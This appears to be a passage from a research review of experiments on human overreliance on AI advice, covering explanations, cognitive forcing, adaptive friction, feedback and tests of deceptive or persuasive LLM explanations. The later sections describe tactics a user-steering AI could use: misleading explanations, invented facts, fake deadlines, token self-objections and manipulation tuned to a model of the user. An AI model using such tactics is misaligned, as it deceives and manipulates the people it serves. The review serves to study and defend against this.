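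Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The explanation was the AI's path, highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path as an explanation reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 × 50 squares), where finding the exit unaided took the most work, but made no detectable difference in medium (25 × 25) or small (10 × 10) ones. Without the explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones.

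The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. In medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people with no explanation. Both formats gave the same path, so the difference must come from the work needed to use it. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw it. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimate most of their effects as coefficients in a statistical model, which show the direction more clearly than the size.

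Two further experiments examined what people gain from checking. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The researchers also measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation as well, and the researchers adjusted the smaller sum over five choices. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

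A simplified model shows how these results fit together. Let b be the value of a correct answer, e the AI's error rate, s the effort of solving the task and c the effort of checking the explanation. A person has three options:

- accept the advice unchecked, worth (1 − e)b on average;
- ignore it and solve the task, worth b − s;
- check the explanation and solve the task only if the advice fails, worth b − c − es on average.

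The table uses invented values, with b = 100 and e = 0.2.

| Maze | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, no explanation (s = 60) | 80 | 40 | not available | Accept |
| Large, written directions (s = 60, c = 30) | 80 | 40 | 58 | Accept |
| Large, highlighted path (s = 60, c = 5) | 80 | 40 | 83 | Check |
| Small, highlighted path (s = 5, c = 5) | 80 | 95 | 94 | Solve |

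Only the highlighted path in the large maze changes what a sensible person does. People would solve the small maze themselves anyway. Higher rewards also favour solving the maze over accepting the advice. If a correct answer is worth 400, solving the large maze without an explanation is worth 340, while accepting the advice is worth only 320.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. Most explanations in this research instead show how the AI reached its answer. For example, when an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the explanation typically lists the factors that most influenced the prediction. A judge can find the list sensible and still have no way to tell whether the prediction is right.

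Fok sorts 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such advantage, and three showed it but people did equally well without the explanations. Fok sorted these experiments after their results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than the maze experiments, which directly varied how much effort checking took.

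### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Across many experiments, explanations have improved accuracy only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies that compared groups of people on classification tasks ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). People who had an AI's advice with explanations outscored people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outscored people who had the advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of participants' scores is 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 percentage points.

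Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The extra gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

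Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it leaves open whether the small gain came from better judgement or from more copying. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, had judged each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and some groups also saw the two partial verdicts, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right for exactly 75% of them.

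Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance, but there was no sign that they helped people catch errors. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

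One possible reason is that explanations have opposing effects. In an experiment in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced the harm done by consulting the AI. But they also led people to trust its competence more and place more of the responsibility on it, which made them rely on it too much.

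The car experiment shows how average accuracy can hide a drop in people's resistance to wrong advice. The table compares the group that saw only the combined verdict with the group that also saw the partial verdicts, with an explanation for each verdict. The 60 people in each group made 960 decisions, 720 with right advice and 240 with wrong advice.

| | Combined verdict only | All verdicts with explanations | Change |
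| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 488 | 557 | +69 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 105 | 85 | −20 |
| Correct decisions | 593 | 642 | +49 |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |

Accuracy rose by 5 points although people rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so accepting more advice in general raised accuracy. Accepting all of it would have raised accuracy further, to 75%. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

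When the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the partial verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing, which suggests that participants did not take disagreement as a warning.

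### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons why its answer is correct, which a user could check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations and links to sources on 308 people. Participants answered factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers made the responses with real AI products and picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

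| Response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations again made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, though they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong ones. This was partly because the wrong answer to a question was often the one people would have guessed.

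Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When sources were available and the chatbot was wrong, people rejected its answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's links.

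It is harder to tell whether people read the explanations. Adding an explanation to a correct answer without sources increased the average time on a question by only about two seconds. But people without an explanation were much more likely to write a follow-up question, which may have taken some of their time.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of about 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that some people noticed the contradictions, although with only three such explanations, the difference could also reflect the particular questions. Even when the explanation contradicted itself,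 people accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

### What honest mistakes can show about steering

These discouraging results probably also apply to an AI that is steering its users. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues, nobody had selected the AI's mistakes for being convincing, yet explanations did not generally help people catch them and sometimes made them harder to catch. An AI that can choose its arguments to suit a hidden aim should be able to get bad advice accepted at least as easily. Kim and colleagues came a little closer to this situation by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, although they describe the resulting responses as similar to its ordinary ones.

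The encouraging results are less likely to carry over to an AI that is trying to steer the user. Explanations worked in the large mazes because a wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the error. A steering AI would have no reason to make its errors visible. It could give reasons that take a long time to check, or a true reason that does not settle the question. Many personal decisions, such as how to resolve a quarrel with a friend, also have no agreed answer to check against.

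Under the effort model, explanations may also protect users less when the AI is rarely wrong. If an AI is wrong only 5% of the time instead of 20%, accepting its advice unchecked in the large maze is worth 95 points, while checking the highlighted path is worth 92, so even an explanation that is easy to check goes unused. This would help a steering AI that builds up a good record on cheap products before one expensive purchase, although the higher stakes might prompt the user to check.

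In one respect, these experiments could make steering look harder to detect than it is, because a user might eventually notice that a steering AI's bad advice keeps favouring the same aim. The experiments cannot show whether people would notice, or how much bad advice they would accept first, because the sessions last only about fifteen minutes and the AI has no aim to discover.

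## Experiments on making users think first and on adapting to the user

Explanations often fail because people do not check them. Cognitive forcing tries to fix this by making people think first. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. An interface can make users give their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion, make them wait for it, show it only if they ask, or make them answer a question about it. In nearly all of this research, as in the experiments on explanations, the AI makes mistakes but has no aim of its own.

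### Delaying the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that had few carbohydrates.

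In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestions with an explanation that estimated how much each swap would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanation, but people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. Results for the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

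| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing cut the share of people who removed the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice from 64% to 48%. But people got 27% of these questions right with forcing, compared with 49% without an AI, so most of the harm from the bad advice remained. For the complete swap, people copied the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, which was not a significant difference.

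Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. Since people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, they chose correctly what to remove from those meals 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. So some of the protection seems to have come from people using the AI less, including when it could have helped them.

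To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among those low in it, which was not statistically significant. The two groups' gains were more alike for the simpler choice of what to remove, where accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Forcing may get almost anyone to look at the plate again, but finding the best replacement may take further effort that only some people choose to make.

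Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. On average, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by asking users which they prefer could therefore end up with one that protects them less.

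### Forcing in longer tasks

People can judge a suggested ingredient in seconds, but chatbots also produce plans and drafts that take minutes to read. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such texts with 214 people. GPT-4o had produced a plan, and a draft based on it, for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to choose a step and work out what the AI had assumed in including it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the mistake.

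According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the results are less clear. People who answered it missed significantly fewer mistakes than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions question than in the control group (0.45 times the odds). However, the researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round in this model, because tasks with mistakes also appear easier to judge in it than those without, the opposite of the raw figures. If they did, the odds of accurate feedback would be higher with the assumptions question than in the control group.

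Users' impressions were a poor guide to what reduced overreliance. They rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either alone, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the assumptions question, but one participant called it "more annoying than helpful", and another complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

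Other attempts at cognitive forcing have also disappointed. Some interfaces give only part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the methods that have reduced overreliance, but *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial explanations reduce it less than full ones. It also cites earlier work in which forcing failed to counteract a biased AI. In its own experiment, forcing had no detectable benefit against a chatbot that steered people.

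In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built obstacles, or "friction", into every exchange with a chatbot. They asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with each of six such designs, with an ordinary chatbot, and with no AI.

| Obstacle | How people reacted |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt | One called it "not a good trade-off"; some padded their prompts with repeated letters or pasted in earlier replies |
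| Users must draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | Frustration rose less than with any other obstacle |
| The reply is visible only while users hold down four keys | With both hands occupied, people struggled to scroll |
| The reply disappears after 15 seconds, and users must unlock it again | Some lost the text before they had finished reading |
| Each reply is one sentence long | People split up their requests, sending about six prompts per paragraph instead of two |
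| The chatbot replies only with questions | It helped some people think, but frustrated those who wanted information to support their argument |

All six obstacles increased workload, and people took longer on average with each one than when writing without AI. People also felt more strongly that the text was their own, and with five of the six obstacles they remembered more of it afterwards. Chen and Gero planted no mistakes in the replies, so these benefits are not evidence that people judged the chatbot's claims any better. A practical weakness is that people who pad their prompts to get around an obstacle do none of the extra thinking it was meant to cause.

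### Adapting help to the user's trust

If friction annoys everyone and helps only sometimes, a system could use it only when people are likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this idea using people's trust in the AI as the signal of a likely mistake. Each participant answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Participants with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms.

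Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors relied on the AI too much when their trust was high, switching to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. They relied on it too little when their trust was low, rejecting 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant used a simple rule based on the user's latest rating:

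- if trust was 4 or lower, it gave reasons for its answer;
- if trust was between 5 and 8, it gave only its answer and confidence;
- if trust was 9 or 10, it gave a counter-explanation, meaning one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

For example, a doctor with high trust might read that the symptoms point to bronchitis but that another illness is possible. The researchers tested the low-trust and high-trust parts of the rule separately before combining them, with 30 people in each group for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

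Giving users reasons when their trust was low reduced their rejection of correct advice by 13–31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. Giving counter-explanations when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Using both led to higher accuracy than using either alone.

Counter-explanations worked less well when they appeared with every answer. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine such warnings less closely when they appear every time. Always giving supporting reasons also lowered the doctors' accuracy.

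A pause could partly replace the counter-explanations. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced overreliance. People with low trust instead saw a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. The message did not help, and it was poorly suited to protecting people from manipulation because it tried to raise their trust with a false claim.

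Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science experiment with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The model answered each question ten times. The system presented the most common answer as the advice, and the share of attempts that gave that answer as the model's confidence. For a counter-explanation, it used the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one.

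| Moments of low or high trust | No adaptation | Adaptive assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These results are promising but may overstate the benefit. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but could not do the same with moments of high trust. A counter-explanation may lower someone's trust, which excludes their later answers from the high-trust ones, so the remaining high-trust moments may come from different kinds of people in each group. Across all disagreements with the AI, regardless of trust, counter-explanations still improved results in almost every case, but by less.

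The method also depends on the AI arguing effectively against its own advice. An AI that steers users could gain credibility by offering a weak objection that makes it appear balanced, so a separate system would have to write the counter-explanations.

### Estimating trust, expertise and habits

Few people would agree to rate their trust after every answer from a chatbot, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate it. One of their formulas updates an estimate τ after each question, with a = 1 if the AI was right and a = 0 if it was wrong:

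new τ = r(2a − 1) + (1 − r) × old τ

The estimate starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1, and r determines how much the latest result counts. With an invented value of r = 0.3, two correct answers raise the estimate to 0.3 and then to 0.51. One mistake then lowers it to about 0.06, so trust is lost quickly under this formula.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared five methods of estimating users' trust on people whose data they had not used to develop them. The best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. None of the methods scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of high or low trust, where 1 would mean finding every such moment without false alarms. A system that relied on these estimates would often show counter-explanations at the wrong time, and so lose some of the advantage over always showing them. The formulas also require information about whether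 the AI was right. This is rarely available to an ordinary chatbot, and if it were, the chatbot could correct its wrong answers instead.

A system could also adapt to the user's expertise, an idea Katherine Collins and colleagues proposed in 2024 as "selective friction". In their experiment, people answered questions on several topics and could consult a language model. On some topics, they first saw an extra button that reminded them how their expertise compared with the model's. They consulted the model less often on those topics, with little effect on accuracy. But their behaviour also changed on topics without the button, so friction aimed at one kind of question can affect how people use an AI on other questions.

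Another approach is to measure how often each person accepts wrong advice. Srinivasan and Thomason describe work by Swaroop and colleagues that uses probe questions to estimate how likely someone is to overrely later. A system could, for instance, include a few suggestions it knows are wrong, count how many each person accepts, and add friction only for people who accept many. However, Ghosh and colleagues report that the people whom Swaroop's group identified as "over-reliers" put in less effort. In the meal experiment, people who disliked mental effort gained less from forcing on the full task. The people selected for extra friction may therefore be among those who benefit least from it.

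### Feedback on whether the answer was right

Feedback gives people a reason to revise their trust in an AI, and it doesn't require an estimate of their state. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Its three experiments involved 1,372 people and used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

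Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It always answered confidently and with a short justification. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it scored 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although around half of its answers were wrong.

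The third experiment tested whether feedback could change this. One group learned after each question whether their answer was correct, and also earned 20 cents for each correct answer. A control group received neither the feedback nor the bonus. All participants also answered one question without access to the chatbot.

| Share of correct answers | Control group | Feedback and bonus | Gain in points |
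| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% | 21.8 |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% | 12.5 |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% | 14.8 |

Feedback and pay together therefore helped people resist wrong answers without making them reject right ones. But the gain was largest when there was no chatbot, which suggests that much of the improvement came from people trying harder in general. The gap in accuracy between questions where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong, including questions on which people chose not to consult it, fell only from about 38 points to 35.5. Even with feedback and a bonus, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 57.9% of the time.

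Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from feedback. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher reward alone made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, so pay may also explain part of Shaw and Nave's gain. Participants in the trust experiments learned the correct answer after every question and still overrelied on the AI when their trust was high. Feedback may even have contributed to this overreliance, because seeing a run of correct answers gives people a good reason to trust the AI just before it makes a mistake.

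The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. When these people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all three experiments. This fits with the benefit of forced pauses and suggests why a manipulative chatbot might invent a deadline.

Such immediate and reliable feedback is also rare outside experiments. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with a friend may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Even with a purchase, the buyer finds out about the product they chose but not about the better one the chatbot left out.

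### Whether knowing the user makes AI more persuasive

Adaptive help needs information about users that a manipulator could also exploit, for example to choose whom to target. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, the chatbot's mistakes reduced accuracy more among people who trusted AI more, and less among those who enjoyed mental effort or scored higher on a short intelligence test. An operator that knew these traits could make its worst offers only to the people most likely to accept them, without changing its argument.

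Evidence is more divided on whether an AI becomes more persuasive by tailoring the argument itself to the user. In 2024, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported experiments with 1,788 people in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match a psychological profile, such as a personality trait or political ideology. The matched messages influenced people more than untailored ones, for both consumer products and political appeals. ChatGPT could write them from a short instruction naming the trait.

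That same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts published a larger test with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote political messages and tailored some of them to what participants had said about their background and politics. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that such models may persuade through good general arguments rather than through tailoring.

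Conversation might make personal information more useful, because the AI can keep adjusting its argument. In an experiment published in 2025 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where one side did better. Without this information, it did not differ significantly from human debaters. Both results compare GPT-4 with people, so they do not directly measure how much the information added.

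These studies don't establish how much more persuasive tailored messages are, and the difference may depend on the topic and on what the AI knows. But the untailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's test were also persuasive, so a rule that stopped chatbots from using personal profiles would probably leave much of their influence in place.

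## Experiments on explanations written to mislead

Most explanations tested so far came from an AI that had no incentive to get people to accept its mistakes. An AI that is trying to steer people can write and choose explanations for their effect on the reader. Researchers have begun to test this by giving people wrong answers with explanations meant to make those answers convincing.

### Wrong labels and misleading reasons

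For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each one, and could then revise the rating. About half the participants judged news headlines and the rest trivia. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either a bare label, such as "This is FALSE", or a label with an explanation. Around half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

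One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US organization that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for April 2. The honest explanation labelled it false because the organization had said nothing about such an event. The misleading explanation labelled it true because Planned Parenthood would launch a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh.

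The table gives the average final ratings of headlines, worked out from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| AI's verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label misled people more than the explanation did, so hiding the explanations would have left most of the AI's influence in place. Without any explanation, the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. A misleading explanation increased each effect by about 0.25 points, which was enough to make people find the false headlines more believable, on average, than the true ones.

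For trivia, wrong labels had an even larger effect, and adding explanations made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need reasons to change their minds. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, the version published at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2025, reports only the results for headlines, which 589 people judged.

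Both versions also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of misleading explanations, because someone who already rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

### Who resisted, and which explanations failed

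Participants also took a short test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an answer that comes to mind quickly. People with higher scores were not significantly better at resisting wrong labels, whether or not the labels came with explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to an AI that appears to be a fact-checker, even if they would normally think harder.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more when it came with a misleading explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's verdict, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

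Some misleading explanations were logically invalid, meaning the label would not follow even if the explanation were true. The bus tour is an example, since a tour for one campaign does not show that anyone announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". People believed false headlines less when the misleading explanation was invalid, by about 0.2 points according to the model's coefficients. Validity made no significant difference to belief in true headlines.

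This result gives some hope that people notice bad logic, but it rests on only 11 false headlines. Four had misleading explanations that were logically valid and seven had misleading explanations that were not, and no headline had both. The seven included a report that former US vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which readers may have doubted whatever the explanation.

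### Tests with newer models

The explanations in these experiments came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used Llama 3.3, a newer Meta model, to write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They showed 205 people 40 answers each, 30 of them wrong, and asked them to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and say what they based the rating on.

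In about 65% of cases, people said they had judged the answer by its explanation, and they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 and 4.59). When people used their own knowledge, trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. The difference in the first group is small partly because of how the researchers sorted the ratings, since someone who spotted a mistake would probably have said they used their own knowledge. Participants made no decisions, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

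Explanations in a neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattering or sympathetic ones, and citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject. An AI that tries to steer users may therefore be more convincing when it writes like a careful expert than when it uses obvious emotional pressure. A cautious user would also look for citations, but these protect only if somebody opens them, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened them.

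Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, tested longer arguments written by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The 602 participants gave their views on ten issues, such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat, before and after reading an argument of about 250 to 300 words on each. Different groups read arguments that used one of eight deceptive tactics, a mixture of three tactics, or only truthful information.

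When an argument opposed the reader's existing view, two tactics changed opinions significantly more than truthful arguments did. Inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly moved people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time. Making a claim too vague to disprove and then demanding that opponents disprove it did so 57.3% of the time. Mixing tactics was no more effective than using the strongest one alone.

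In this experiment, people with more knowledge of the topic or higher cognitive reflection were harder to persuade against their existing view. This differs from the GPT-3 result, perhaps because participants here were weighing an argument rather than accepting a fact-checker's verdict. Cognitive reflection may help in some settings, but it is not a reliable defence.

Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while reading. One found a statistic "too absurdly high" but still thought the general claim could be true. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning petrol cars, yet went from strongly opposing the ban to being neutral. A defence that helps people spot a false number may therefore not stop them from accepting the conclusion that number supports.

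### Explanations fitted to a model of the reader

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) automated the choice of a misleading explanation. Their participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI recommended an answer and explained it by scoring how strongly each feature of the case, such as a person's age or a word in a text, supported or counted against that answer.

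The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to such recommendations and explanations. They used these records to train a small neural network, H, to predict a person's decision from the case x, the AI's recommendation y and the explanation e. Its predictions were right 65–79% of the time, depending on the task. A computer then searched for a new explanation e′ that would make

H(x, y, e′) = the decision the researchers wanted

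while the scores in e′ still added up to support the AI's recommendation. In an invented example, the AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The altered explanation gives +0.6 for earlier offences and −0.5 for age. The total of +0.1 still supports the prediction, but the large negative score may lead the reader to reject it.

To test harmful use, the researchers altered explanations to try to make people's decisions unfair. In the reoffending task, for instance, they wanted people to predict "will reoffend" whenever the defendant was Black and "will not reoffend" whenever the defendant was white. They compared the altered explanations with two standard kinds, and everyone working on a given case saw the same AI recommendation.

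They measured unfairness by how much people's error rates differed between groups, for example how often people wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. The altered explanations significantly increased unfairness on one such measure in three of the four tasks. The effect on toxic texts was weaker and did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

To help people, the researchers altered explanations to steer them towards the answer from a method that combined the AI's prediction with a person's independent judgement. This answer was generally more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations made people more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was again toxic texts, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

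Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whether the purpose was harmful or helpful. These ratings would therefore not have revealed the manipulation. As in the shop example, the same model of the user was used for opposite goals. A company that records millions of conversations would have far more data for building such a model than Li and Yin had.

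### Persuasion by volume of facts

An AI can also persuade by supplying more facts than a person can check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

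A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with a control group. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, 27% more. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences before making an argument, worked less well than the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the person added only 0.43 points on average, which supports earlier evidence that most of an AI's influence does not depend on a personal profile.

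The researchers then counted checkable claims in the conversations. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These figures do not prove that the claims alone caused the difference, because the instructions may also have changed other features of the conversations.

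The claims were mostly accurate, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Telling it to use facts therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims from about two per conversation to more than nine.

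Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers used a second model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models from Meta 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, although nobody had told the models to lie. In the conditions designed for the greatest persuasion, the estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

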